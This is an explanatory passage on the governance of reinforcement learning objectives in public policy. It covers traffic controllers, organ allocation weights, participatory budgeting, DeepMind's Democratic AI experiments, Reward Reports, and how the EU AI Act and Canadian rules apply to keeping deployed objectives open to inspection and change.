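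The model's training had two stages. The team first built a set of 3,000 traffic situations, and 11 human experts checked or corrected the proposed best signal phase for each. Most of the reward in this stage came from choosing the same phase as the experts. The model then trained on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, with a reward based on queue length and waiting time. The first stage teaches the model the experts' judgement, including any habit of putting drivers first. The second can move it away from that judgement if another choice produces shorter queues.

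Zou and colleagues report that average queues fell by more than 5% and that operators' workload for planning signal phases and responding to incidents fell by more than half. The workload figure is unusual because it measures an effect on the people who run the system. The lighter workload could be a benefit, especially if operators use the time to deal with problems that the model misses. But operators who intervene less may also notice fewer of those problems.

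## Who chooses the objective

The experts who checked the training examples for Zou and colleagues' signal controller were also deciding who should wait. Traffic experts know a lot about how queues form, but it isn't obvious that they should make this decision.

### Six decisions and who makes them by default

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups count | The engineer, often by using whatever sensors exist | Whether a group's losses can affect the result at all |
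| What to measure | The engineer, or the author of an earlier paper | Whether a full bus counts as one vehicle or 40 people |
| The welfare function | The researcher, often by adding everything up | How much one group may lose so that another gains |
| The allowed actions | The software designer and the operator | Which remedies anyone can consider |
| The simulator | The model's builders, sometimes decades earlier | Which harms exist and how people react |
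| The final pick | The researcher who publishes, or the official who signs | Which group has to live with the worse outcome |

All six are political choices in the ordinary sense. The people affected disagree about them, evidence alone can't settle the disagreement, and the result binds even those who opposed it.

An official who makes only the final choice has to accept the other five decisions as already made. In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues decided before training began that every tax schedule would share the revenue equally among the workers, so an official could not have chosen one that gave more of it to the poorest.

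A council doesn't need to vote on every setting. On Elgin Street, the learning rate greatly affected how long pedestrians waited. Few councillors would want to debate a learning rate, but they might well want to know that pedestrians could wait much less with hardly any change in overall delay. A workable rule is for engineers to refer a technical setting to officials whenever changing it noticeably alters one group's results.

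### Power over fisheries and the climate

*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman et al., 2022) examines how reinforcement learning shifts power between resource users, governing bodies and private industry. It distinguishes three kinds of power: making decisions, setting the agenda, and "world-making", which is roughly the power to define the situation that everyone else argues about.

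One example is a learned policy that sets fishing quotas. The fisheries agency may still sign the quota, so it seems to keep the power to decide. But whoever writes the reward and lists the possible quotas sets the agenda, for instance by counting profit but not jobs in small ports. Whoever builds the fish model has a third kind of power. If the model treats the whole stock as one number, fishers who know that a particular bay is nearly empty can't express that in the model's terms.

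Their climate example is a World-Earth model, which simulates human society and the planet together. The three-variable model that Rudd-Jones and colleagues divided into regions is one such model. Its agents cannot pay another region to protect a forest, so a country that wanted such payments would have to get the model changed before it could argue for them.

Private companies gain influence because agencies may depend on them for computing, data and expertise. Chapman and colleagues treat these companies as stakeholders in practice, even though they have no formal place in the decision. Depending on them also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If a fish stock collapses, the agency can blame the system, and the company can say it optimised the reward it was given.

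The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much power has moved. Part of the shift predates reinforcement learning, since fisheries agencies have long relied on models that few fishers can check. Reinforcement learning adds a learned policy that can turn the model's assumptions directly into quotas, leaving people fewer chances to object.

### Elected officials

The most familiar answer is that elected officials should choose. Engineers would train several policies and show a council how each one affects drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians, and the council would vote in public. Voters can remove councillors they disagree with, but not engineers. Councillors can also weigh a faster junction against things that aren't in traffic models, such as a promise to a local school.

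The threat of removal is a weak check on these choices because an election covers hundreds of issues at once. Hardly anyone will vote out a mayor over how much a minute of a pedestrian's time counts. Officials may also misjudge what they are approving. They could easily have done so with Zhao and colleagues' instruction about emergency vehicles, because its wording did not indicate how few east–west drivers would get through.

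A defender can reply that councils already approve budgets without checking every line and are still accountable for them. On this view, councils need a table of minutes and injuries for each group, with the weights in an appendix. That seems right, but there is little evidence for it. The Colorado water managers were staff, not politicians, and their disagreements suggest that a council would still need to vote at the end.

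### Experts and the allocation of lungs

Experts often end up choosing the objective by default. The best argument for giving them this role deliberately is that they know what effects the numbers in the objective will have. For example, a surgeon knows how a long journey affects a donated lung, and most voters don't.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, has left an unusually good record of experts choosing weights. It didn't use reinforcement learning, but its new rules give each candidate a composite score that is a weighted sum. The old rules, as OPTN (2020) explains, separated patients by hard boundaries, such as whether they were inside or outside a circle on the map.

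To find the weights, participants compared attributes two at a time and said how much more important one was than the other. This method is called the analytic hierarchy process. If someone considers urgency three times as important as age, and age twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 6:2:1.

Members of the transplant community could take part from 4 August to 1 October 2020 (OPTN, 2020). The lung committee then compared the community's weights with its own and with existing policy, and it planned to repeat the exercise itself on 23 October (OPTN, 2020). So the committee set the weights with input from the public. The table gives the committee's final weights and three of the alternatives it sent for modelling (OPTN, 2021).

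| Attribute | Committee | Equal weight on survival before and after | More for placement | More for biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 29% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| Survival after transplant | 13% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| Biology (patients who are hard to match) | 17% | 17% | 11% | 40% |
| Being a child | 31% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
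| Efficient placement | 6% | 6% | 40% | 11% |

The obvious objection is that medical training doesn't show whether being a child should count more than twice as much as survival after the operation. Experts can reply that they will estimate the consequences and leave the value judgements to others. UNOS, which ran the system, wanted a model that separated clinical decisions from ethical ones.

The separation is hard to maintain in practice. Weimer, who studied these proposals, describes values and evidence as interrelated. One reason is that a weight is meaningless without a rating scale. Suppose placement has a weight of 6 points. If the rating falls from full marks to zero over 500 miles, each mile lowers a patient's score by 0.012 points. If it falls over 5,000 miles, each mile lowers the score by a tenth as much. An expert who sets the scale can therefore undo much of the public's input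 on the weight.

Even so, the lung process is a good model for cities because it made the weights visible and tested alternatives before adopting any. But the participants volunteered, so they weren't a random sample of the people affected, and the American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2021) complained that it was unclear how anyone could change the weights later.

### Residents with a budget

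Residents can also choose for themselves. The Transport Authority for the Amsterdam region has let them do this through participatory value evaluation. Participants see a list of transport projects with their effects and costs, then choose a set that fits a limited budget. Analysts use these choices to work out how much weight people gave each effect.

Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019), in *Participatory Value Evaluation*, report an exercise with 2,498 people in which projects for safety, cyclists and pedestrians had the highest social value and projects to save car drivers time had a lower one. Most rewards for learned traffic signals give more weight to drivers' time than to safety, cyclists or pedestrians. The comparison is only suggestive, since people who value a new cycle path may feel differently about a few seconds at a red light.

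*How the Transport Authority for the Amsterdam region directly involves citizens* (Winnips, 2024) describes a later exercise that presented costs as household taxes. A €40 million investment appeared as a one-off tax of €47.80 per household, and a €50 million investment as €59.75. The analysis produced a coefficient for one unit of each effect. Dividing one coefficient by another gives an exchange rate between effects, which the designer of a weighted sum needs. The exercise's purpose was to evaluate transport projects, not to train a learned policy.

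The best argument for asking residents is that they know their own streets and have to live with the outcome. The main worry is that they will put their own interests first. *Analyzing citizens' views on new spatial-infrastructure projects*, a master's thesis that used data from the region, found that people were more likely to choose projects where they lived. They also preferred many cheap projects to a few expensive ones, so an official could perhaps make a scheme more popular by splitting it into smaller projects.

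Supporters can reply that a fixed budget makes people give something up, and that people who favour a familiar street aren't always being selfish, since it may be the only street whose problems they know. But if most participants come from the city centre, analysts need to adjust for that before using the weights elsewhere.

### Democratic AI

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2022) is the most direct attempt to train a system on people's votes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a way of sharing money that most players of a game would vote for.

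Four people play together for ten rounds. In each round, one "head" player receives 10 coins and the three "tail" players receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Players keep some coins and put the rest into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A rule then divides the fund.

The team started with three rules from political philosophy. *Strict egalitarian* sharing gives everyone the same amount. *Libertarian* sharing gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. *Liberal egalitarian* sharing bases each player's share on the fraction of their own coins they gave, so a poor player who gives everything earns more than a rich one who gives half.

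Suppose the head player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and each tail player puts in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Paid to head | Paid to each tail | Head's total | Each tail's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

A head player who kept everything would finish the round with at least 10 coins, so contributing leaves them worse off under two of these rules. Liberal egalitarian sharing is best for tail players in this example, but only while the head player keeps contributing. In the experiments, head players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

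The training had four steps:

1. The team recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate them.
2. These virtual players also voted. Each was more likely to vote for the rule that had paid them more relative to the coins they started with.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted a new sharing rule to win as many virtual votes as possible against liberal egalitarian sharing, the strongest of the existing rules in a simulated tournament.
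4. New people played under two rival rules and voted. Their games improved the virtual players, and the team repeated the cycle.

The learned rule resembled liberal egalitarian sharing, but it also returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. The system had no memory of earlier rounds, which made the rule simple enough to draw as a chart.

| Opponent | Votes for the learned rule | Number of voters |
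|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% | 776 |
| Libertarian | 61% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% | 1,744 |
| A rule trained on selfish virtual players | 57% | 736 |
| Human referees | 62% | 244 |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They rewarded poor players too little for giving generously.

The learned rule did not consistently beat liberal egalitarian sharing, the best existing rule. It won 64.5% of the votes when everyone started with the same number of coins, but 47.4%, statistically a tie, in the most unequal groups, where players had the most to disagree about.

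The voting model also contains a value judgement. It divides each payment by the player's starting coins, so one coin paid to a tail player who started with 2 affects the predicted vote as much as five coins paid to the head. It leaves out the coins players kept and any willingness to vote for a fair rule against their own interest. Koster and colleagues had found in pilot studies that relative payments predicted real votes best. That is a reasonable defence of the choice, but it means the system predicts self-interested votes in this game.

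The rule trained on selfish virtual players is perhaps the most informative comparison. In unequal groups it paid mainly the three tail players, who form a majority. Head players soon stopped contributing, and everyone, including the tail players, ended up worse off. The head players, though a minority, had some protection because they could withhold their money. Pedestrians at a junction have nothing to withhold from a signal controller, so training a system to win votes there might not lead it to protect them.

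### Whether winning votes is enough

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI". They describe the work as essentially experimental economics with machine learning added, and argue that democracy is much more than majority voting. In their view, it also needs leaders who make strategic decisions and are accountable for them, organisations that represent particular groups, and open conflict over questions with no agreed answer.

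Their most important point for designers is that people's preferences can change when they deliberate about a problem together. A driver who hears why a blind neighbour avoids a crossing may stop caring about a ten-second delay, but a system that simply collects preferences and adds them up would still use the driver's first answer.

They similarly criticize Zheng and colleagues' hope that open code would make economic policy more democratic. They argue that publishing the code would be "a hollow form of democratization" without a public process in which people can discuss it and act on what they find.

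Koster and colleagues accept some of this in advance. They call their work a research method, reject "AI government", and say that elected representatives should keep control of implementing policies. They also acknowledge that a majority could exploit a minority. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, concede in their 2025 review *Deep mechanism design* that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy. They add that researchers still choose which people to sample and how to combine their preferences.

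A city could meet part of the objection by putting deliberation before the vote. It could pick residents at random, pay them for their time, show them what several learned policies do to each group, and let them question the engineers before they recommend a policy. This gives people time to learn and change their minds, which a survey doesn't. But a few dozen unelected people would be speaking for a whole city, so it makes sense for them to advise a council that makes the final decision.

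Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models might help such a group find common ground. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that AI should support deliberation without replacing the slow work of people dealing with each other. None of these researchers tested whether deliberation leads to better rewards for a learned policy, so the case for it rests on experience in other settings.

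### A shared pool and a different objective

The DeepMind group dropped voting as the training objective in its next study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). Here the planner maximises the total that players keep. It hands out resources from a pool of 200 units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, up to the pool's limit. The game ends if the pool runs out.

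Giving everyone equal amounts usually failed, because players could keep their share and rely on others to refill the pool. When players instead received amounts in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing afterwards. They then had nothing to return, so they were shut out permanently. About 60% of these games lasted all 40 rounds, but none finished with all four players still taking part.

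The learned policy excluded players who returned too little, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It allocated resources more equally when the pool was fuller. Players took home about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

The team then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It mixes equal and proportional sharing, and the equal part has a weight of

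$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22},$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool. With 180 units left, the rule is still about 90% proportional. With 194, it is about half and half. People can follow the basic idea, which is to reward those who give back when resources are short and share with everyone when they are plentiful.

In a final comparison, a retrained learned policy produced more total income than the simple rule but distributed it less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether the designer aims to maximise total income or to follow the players' stated preferences.

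The comparison of preferences is flawed, though, because players under the simple rule read a clear explanation of how it worked, while players under the learned policy were told only that its goal was to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the preference may be for the explanation. In a real city, that might still be a good reason to choose the simple rule, because residents could check whether they were being treated as promised.

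All the participants in this study came from the United Kingdom and the United States. A four-player game also leaves out most of what makes real resources hard to share. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds one missing feature, a network in which each player has a local pool and exchanges resources with neighbours.

### Inferring values from choices

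Designers can infer people's weights from their behavior instead of asking for them. If commuters regularly pay €4 to save ten minutes, an analyst can value their time at €24 an hour. This method is cheap and includes people who never attend meetings, and a choice that costs money is harder to fake than a survey answer.

However, rich people can pay more for the same ten minutes, so adding up willingness to pay gives them more influence. Mouter and colleagues also object that what people buy for themselves may not reflect what they want from public policy. Someone who drives to work every day may still want the government to build cycle paths. *Making trade offs between the different wellbeing goals of mobility policy*, which describes the later Amsterdam exercise, makes the same distinction between spending private income and spending public money.

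The lung allocation project shows another problem, which is that past decisions may reflect priorities that decision-makers no longer hold. UNOS analysed thousands of past decisions to find the weights that existing policy implied. Farr (2022) reports that distance between donor and recipient accounted for 81% of the score. The committee's new weights give efficient placement 6%. A system that had learned its values from past allocations would have kept prioritising nearby recipients, although the committee no longer thought distance mattered most. The analysis was still useful because it showed the committee how its existing rules weighted each factor.

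*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) combines inference with direct questions. Each person compares pairs of recorded behaviours. For a traffic signal, they might say which of two recordings was safer, which was faster, and which they preferred overall. The method assumes that people broadly agree about what safety means but disagree about how much it matters.

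It turns these answers into a reward for each value by assuming that the chance of preferring recording A to recording B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a recording. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The method then sorts people into groups with similar priorities, estimates a weighted sum for each group, moves people who fit better elsewhere, and repeats. It trains a learned policy for each group along the way and asks for new comparisons of what those policies do.

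Both tests used simulated people with known weights. In one, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 people prioritized a car's progress, safety and comfort differently.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| True sets of priorities | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the method found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Comparisons predicted correctly | 97% | 91% |
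| Same, for an earlier method | 92% | 89% |

The averages could hide someone the method represents badly. If it predicted 14 firefighters perfectly and the fifteenth only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, the average would still be 97%.

Simulated people will also answer more questions than most real people would. Each firefighter began with about 300 training answers, and the car test needed about 400 per person, before any follow-up questions. The researchers built every simulated person to decide by a weighted sum of values, so the tests can't show whether real people think that way. The researchers say practical use will need fewer questions and future work should allow for values that change with the situation.

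If the method worked with real people, officials could see which groups disagree and what each would choose, unlike with a single average. But a junction can run only one learned policy at a time, so someone would still have to choose between the groups, perhaps with one of the voting rules for learned policies.

### Small groups and strategic answers

Suppose 95 drivers and 5 wheelchair users vote on new signal timings that save each driver 5 seconds a day and make each wheelchair user wait 4 minutes longer. The change passes by 95 to 5, although it saves drivers a total of 475 seconds a day and adds 1,200 seconds of waiting for wheelchair users. It would fail if the decision were based on total time instead of votes, but with 300 drivers it would pass on that basis too.

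The safest protection is a constraint that the vote can't override, such as a maximum wait at every crossing. Koster and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare changing the training objective to laws that protect minorities. A majority usually has to approve such limits too, but voters may be more willing to approve a general rule for the whole city in advance than a particular limit that would slow their own drive to work.

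People may also answer strategically. Suppose ten residents think pedestrian safety should have a weight of 20%, and an eleventh says 80% to pull the result upwards. The average rises to about 25%, but the median stays at 20%, so using medians gives people less reason to exaggerate. However, the medians for several weights may not add up to 100%, and rescaling them makes strategic answers somewhat more effective again.

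In the Democratic AI experiment, the chance of playing a rule again equalled its share of the votes. Each vote in a group of four therefore changed that chance by 25 percentage points, and nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. This method is acceptable in a game, but few people would accept a tax system chosen by lottery with only 10% support.

Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people may change their behaviour if they know it will train a system. Rich players could refuse to contribute during the recorded games so that the virtual players would learn to expect this and the planner would learn to pay the rich more. Participants who play for half an hour have little reason to do this, but companies that expect a tax schedule to apply to them for ten years have a much stronger one.

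### People who have no vote

Children, foreigners and future generations can't vote in most of these procedures, but a reward can include what happens to them. For example, a city can include the time children spend waiting outside a school without asking them how much weight it should get. Including their outcomes doesn't give them a say, because someone else still decides what is good for them.

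Parents can speak for their children, at least roughly, but often nobody has to listen when foreigners speak for themselves. For example, voters in a rich region might support a carbon tariff whose main costs fall on exporters in a poor one. A vote limited to the rich region would look democratic but exclude many of the people who pay. Representatives of the poor region should at least help choose the measures and the allowed actions, since a model without payments between regions rules out their most obvious request.

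Future people can't answer a survey or reveal their preferences through their choices. An appointed representative could argue for them when officials set the discount factor or the length of the simulation, but might present their own opinions as those of people who can't disagree. The representative would have better grounds for defending things almost anyone will need, such as food and a tolerable climate, than for guessing how people in 2200 will want to trade income against leisure.

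## Keeping a deployed objective open to inspection and change

The effects of an objective can change after launch, however carefully a city chose it. Suppose a signal controller minimises total delay and counts everyone equally. Bringing the pedestrian green forward would save 100 pedestrians 10 seconds each and delay 200 drivers by 4 seconds each. The pedestrians would gain 1,000 seconds and the drivers would lose 800, so the controller brings the green forward. Five years later there are 300 drivers, who would lose 1,200 seconds, so the controller makes the pedestrians wait. Nobody has changed the reward, and the council that approved "minimise total delay" may not know that pedestrians now wait longer.

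### How results change while the goal stays the same

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of feedback in a deployed system. *Control feedback* is the system's reaction to what it observes, such as turning a signal green for a queue. A city can test much of this behavior before launch.

*Behaviour feedback* occurs when data from a system's operation shapes later versions of it. Predictive policing, for example, can send more patrols to areas with many recorded arrests, and the patrols then record more arrests there. Similarly, if pedestrians at a junction get tired of waiting and stop using a crossing, the button records fewer presses, and a controller retrained on those records may give the crossing even less time.

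*Exogenous feedback* occurs when the world around the system changes in response to it. For example, routing software in Los Gatos, California, sent drivers onto a shortcut that couldn't handle the traffic, and suburban roads became congested. Gilbert and colleagues argue that designers can't account for all such effects in a reward in advance, so someone has to keep looking for them.

Retraining can also change who waits even when the traffic and the reward stay the same, as a different learning rate did on Elgin Street. A council that approves only the reward has therefore not approved the result, and would need to see each group's outcomes again for every new version.

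### What a Reward Report records

Gilbert and colleagues propose a *Reward Report*, a document that the operator updates for as long as the system runs. Its six sections cover system details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's relationship with institutions and affected people, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents the Reward Report as a third form of documentation beside datasheets, which describe data, and model cards, which describe trained models. A model card might report how accurately a model performs for different groups. A Reward Report also explains why the designers chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and how they scaled the terms of the reward. Issuing a new model card for each version would not document those choices.

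Two parts of the template are especially useful when stakeholders disagree. One is a list of *oversight metrics*, which the operator monitors but leaves out of the reward, along with the reasons why. An engineer who rewards only vehicle delay would have to explain why pedestrian delay is on this list rather than in the reward. The other is a list of *update triggers*, events that force a review before the next scheduled one. A trigger can be a measurement outside its safe range or a demand from a group with the power to request an audit.

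The report ends with a changelog that records each update and the reason for it. Residents can use it to compare what the operator expected with what happened, as long as the operator writes honestly about its mistakes.

There is little evidence that public authorities have taken up the idea. Gilbert and colleagues keep a public collection of reports and invite contributions, but their own examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic system. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) describes the traffic example as a hypothetical deployment. Operators are not obliged to write a report, and a candid one gives critics useful material.

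### A short report for Interstate 24

Two papers contain enough to fill in much of a Reward Report for the speed limits near Nashville. Zhang and colleagues describe the deployment, and *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward formulas that the deployment paper refers to. The last column lists the information that neither paper provides.

| Section | Published | Blank |
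|---|---|---|
| System details | The Tennessee Department of Transportation runs the corridor; the learned policy took over on 8 March 2024 | An end date |
| Intent | Match congestion, slow traffic smoothly and keep it moving, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | Who approved that balance |
| Institutions and people | Traffic centre staff can set lower maximum limits | How drivers or residents can ask for a change |
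| Implementation | Reward formulas; radar readings averaged over 90 seconds; code for the deployed algorithm | Whether any release changed the reward |
| Evaluation | Simulations in which 5%, 50% or 100% of drivers obeyed; warnings, response times and crashes on the road | Travel times and injuries on the road |
| Maintenance | About a month of testing per version, then acceptance tests; 16 releases by December 2024 | A public changelog, review dates and the results that would lead to withdrawal |

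This is a better public record than most systems have. Readers need the formulas as well as the weights because the three terms use different scales. Mobility has the largest weight, but that alone does not show that the system puts traffic flow first.

| Term | Weight | What the formula scores | Largest effect on one step's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 0.2 | −10 if traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30 | −2.0 |
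| Safety | 0.3 | A penalty for a limit more than 10 mph above the next one ahead, and a bonus for some permitted steps | −2.4 |
| Mobility | 0.5 | 0 to 1, rising with the measured speed of traffic | +0.5 |

The penalty for failing to show 30 in a traffic jam is four times the maximum reward for free-flowing traffic, even though adaptability has the smallest weight. Publishing weights without the scales they apply to can therefore mislead readers.

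The mobility formula uses the measured speed of traffic, so the reward depends partly on how fast drivers are moving. The deployment paper's description incorrectly suggests that all three terms score the speed limits on the signs.

The researchers found the weights through an automated search over training settings and kept them because they improved performance. This is a reasonable way to tune a controller, but it doesn't explain why the weights strike the right balance between safety and speed for road users.

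### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves many of its most demanding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a *safety component* in managing road traffic. As of December 2026, those duties don't yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for these traffic systems.

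A system already in use by then is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This can discourage authorities from fixing flaws. Suppose a road authority finds in 2028 that its high-risk traffic system neglects one group. If replacing the reward counts as a significant change, the full set of duties would apply two years earlier than if the authority left the flaw alone.

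Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system used only to improve performance or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May before the amendment, would narrow the category further. Under the draft, a traffic system is high-risk only if a member state has designated its operator as a critical entity under a separate law on protecting essential services. The draft also excludes a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing the controls. The companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that the guidelines aren't binding and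 that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

A European copy of the Interstate 24 system would probably be a safety component, because it warns drivers about queues to prevent crashes. A learned signal controller is harder to classify. If separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights and guarantees a minimum crossing time, the controller's worst failure might be a very long wait. The Act's test for traffic systems is physical danger, so this controller could fall outside the high-risk category even if it divides waiting time unfairly between groups.

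For systems that do qualify, Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation to cover what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters. For a learned policy, that should mean at least a description of the reward, and arguably the weights. But this documentation goes to regulators and certification bodies, not to the public. The instructions that a road authority receives must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, though the Act does not as explicitly require them to explain what the system optimises.

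People affected by traffic systems also get less protection than those affected by most other high-risk systems. The Act exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic, from the requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights and from the right to an explanation of an individual decision. An equality body can still obtain the documentation through the national regulator if it needs it for its work, but the Act gives residents no similar way to find out why, for example, their side street has a four-minute wait.

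### Canada's rules for automated decisions

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to approve an application. A department must assess the system's likely impact before using it, publish the result, and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. It must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge one.

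The directive wouldn't cover most learned traffic controllers. It binds federal departments, but provinces and cities run most roads. Also, setting the length of a green light isn't a decision about a particular applicant. Where the directive does apply, it focuses on impact, explanation and recourse, and doesn't specifically require a department to publish the reward that a system learned to maximise.

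Gilbert and colleagues see value in mandatory assessments like Canada's and in the EU's documentation rules, but object that such frameworks often assume the system will stay the same. Canada's requirement to update assessments partly addresses this objection, but it might still miss a retrained controller that affects pedestrians differently while keeping the same function and scope.

### What an automated system may decide

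A learned policy can exercise only powers that someone has lawfully delegated. These powers differ greatly between traffic, taxation and climate policy, and rules about AI don't settle who had the power to make a decision.

| Public measure | Who usually sets it | What a learned policy could decide | What it could only propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed limits | A road authority, within legal maximums | The limit on each sign at each moment | A higher legal maximum |
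| Tax rates | A legislature | Adjustments under a formula in law | A new tax schedule |
| Emissions targets | National governments, often with their legislatures | Adjustments to permits under a formula in law | The target itself |

On Interstate 24, the road authority lets a learned policy set every sign within fixed legal and operating limits, and the authority can correct a bad choice within minutes.

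Tax officials have much less room to change a deployed objective. Most democracies require a legislature to approve taxes, though it can also approve a formula for adjusting them. Each year, for instance, US officials adjust the income tax brackets using an inflation formula that Congress enacted and that they can't change.

A legislature might try to enact a learned policy in the same way. But giving the system as much freedom as the AI Economist's planner has would hand over almost the whole decision, which some constitutions would probably forbid. A narrower law could let the system move one rate between 38% and 42% and require a vote for anything outside that range, so legislators would at least know the worst case when they passed the law.

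No world legislature can delegate decisions about emissions to a learned policy. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. Negotiators can consult a learned policy, but a deal between simulated regions binds nobody until real governments adopt it. A legislature can automate more within its own jurisdiction. The EU, for example, withholds carbon permits from auction when the surplus passes a threshold written into law. A learned policy could in principle do something similar, but companies that plan investments decades ahead would find a neural network harder to interpret than a threshold.

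### Ways to correct an objective, and what they cost

Publishing how the system works lets outsiders find its mistakes, but also ways to manipulate it. Suppose a tax planner re-estimates each year how strongly people respond to taxes. High earners could agree to cut their hours sharply after a small tax rise, so that the planner concludes taxes discourage work and lowers the rate. At a rate of 50%, someone who earns 60 coins instead of 100 loses 20 coins after tax. If the planner then lowers the rate to 25%, that person keeps an extra 25 coins in every later year they earn 100. One person couldn't shift the estimate much, but a few large companies might.

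Keeping the objective secret is a weak defence against gaming. The AI Economist's simulated high earners learned to shift income between years by trial and error, without access to the planner's reward. Real companies can also experiment, and can pay advisers to help, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage people who can't. A better defence is to use measurements that the affected group doesn't control. If a traffic signal gives priority to full buses, for example, the passenger count should come from an independent sensor instead of the bus company.

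Overrides are the fastest remedy. On Interstate 24, the algorithm makes its own corrections to the proposed speed limits, and the traffic centre's software then checks them before they reach the signs, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the controller to check itself. But an override corrects one decision without changing the objective. If staff extend the same pedestrian green every school day, the reward probably undervalues those pedestrians. Staff should record the reason for each override so that someone can notice the pattern, though they may not have time to do so during an incident.

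Appeals work well for tax bills because a taxpayer can challenge a bill months later, although a tribunal will usually consider only whether officials applied the tax schedule correctly, not whether it is fair. They work badly for traffic lights because a signal's decision is over before anyone could file a complaint. If people had complained about even one in 100,000 of the Interstate 24 system's decisions, there would have been about 350 cases in its first six months.

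Individual appeals still matter when a decision leads to a penalty. The Interstate 24 logs record measured speeds and posted limits every 30 seconds, which could help a driver who disputes a speeding fine. A group right to demand a review makes more sense for long waits at a junction. A city could let disability organisations trigger one whenever the average wait at a crossing exceeds a published limit for two weeks.

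**Expiry dates** force a review even if nobody complains. For example, the amended AI Act gives the Commission five-year powers to adopt certain detailed rules, and the Commission must report on those powers at least nine months before they expire. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke them at any time.

For a reward, the opposite default seems safer, so that approval lapses unless officials renew it after seeing the results for each group. The city then needs a policy to use if approval lapses. Interstate 24 could return to its old rules, but those warned drivers of slow traffic less reliably than the learned policy does, so the road could become less safe if approval lapsed because a committee was too busy to meet. If renewals are very frequent, officials may start approving them without reading the results.

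Retraining with a new reward after a review needn't require much computing. In *MARVEL*, Zhang and colleagues trained the controllers in about 12.5 hours on one desktop computer. Testing each new version takes far longer, but skipping the tests would defeat the purpose of the review.

A city can use these remedies on a system it has bought only if its **contract** allows it. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This protects the provider more directly than the city. A city should therefore negotiate its own right to see the reward formula and its units, receive a record of every retraining, publish results by group, and have the system retrained with different weights. Vendors may charge more for this or decline to bid, especially if they regard the reward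 as a trade secret.

Under the Act, an authority that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's obligations. The original company must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, but the authority still needs staff who can use them.

Publishing a system's code gives outsiders only part of the access they need. The Interstate 24 team published its deployed algorithm with recorded data from a morning peak, so anyone can reproduce the speed limits the system chose. To find out what it would have chosen under a different balance of safety and speed, someone would have to retrain it, and the team did its training in a commercial traffic simulator. A residents' group would need a licence for the simulator and someone who knew how to run it.
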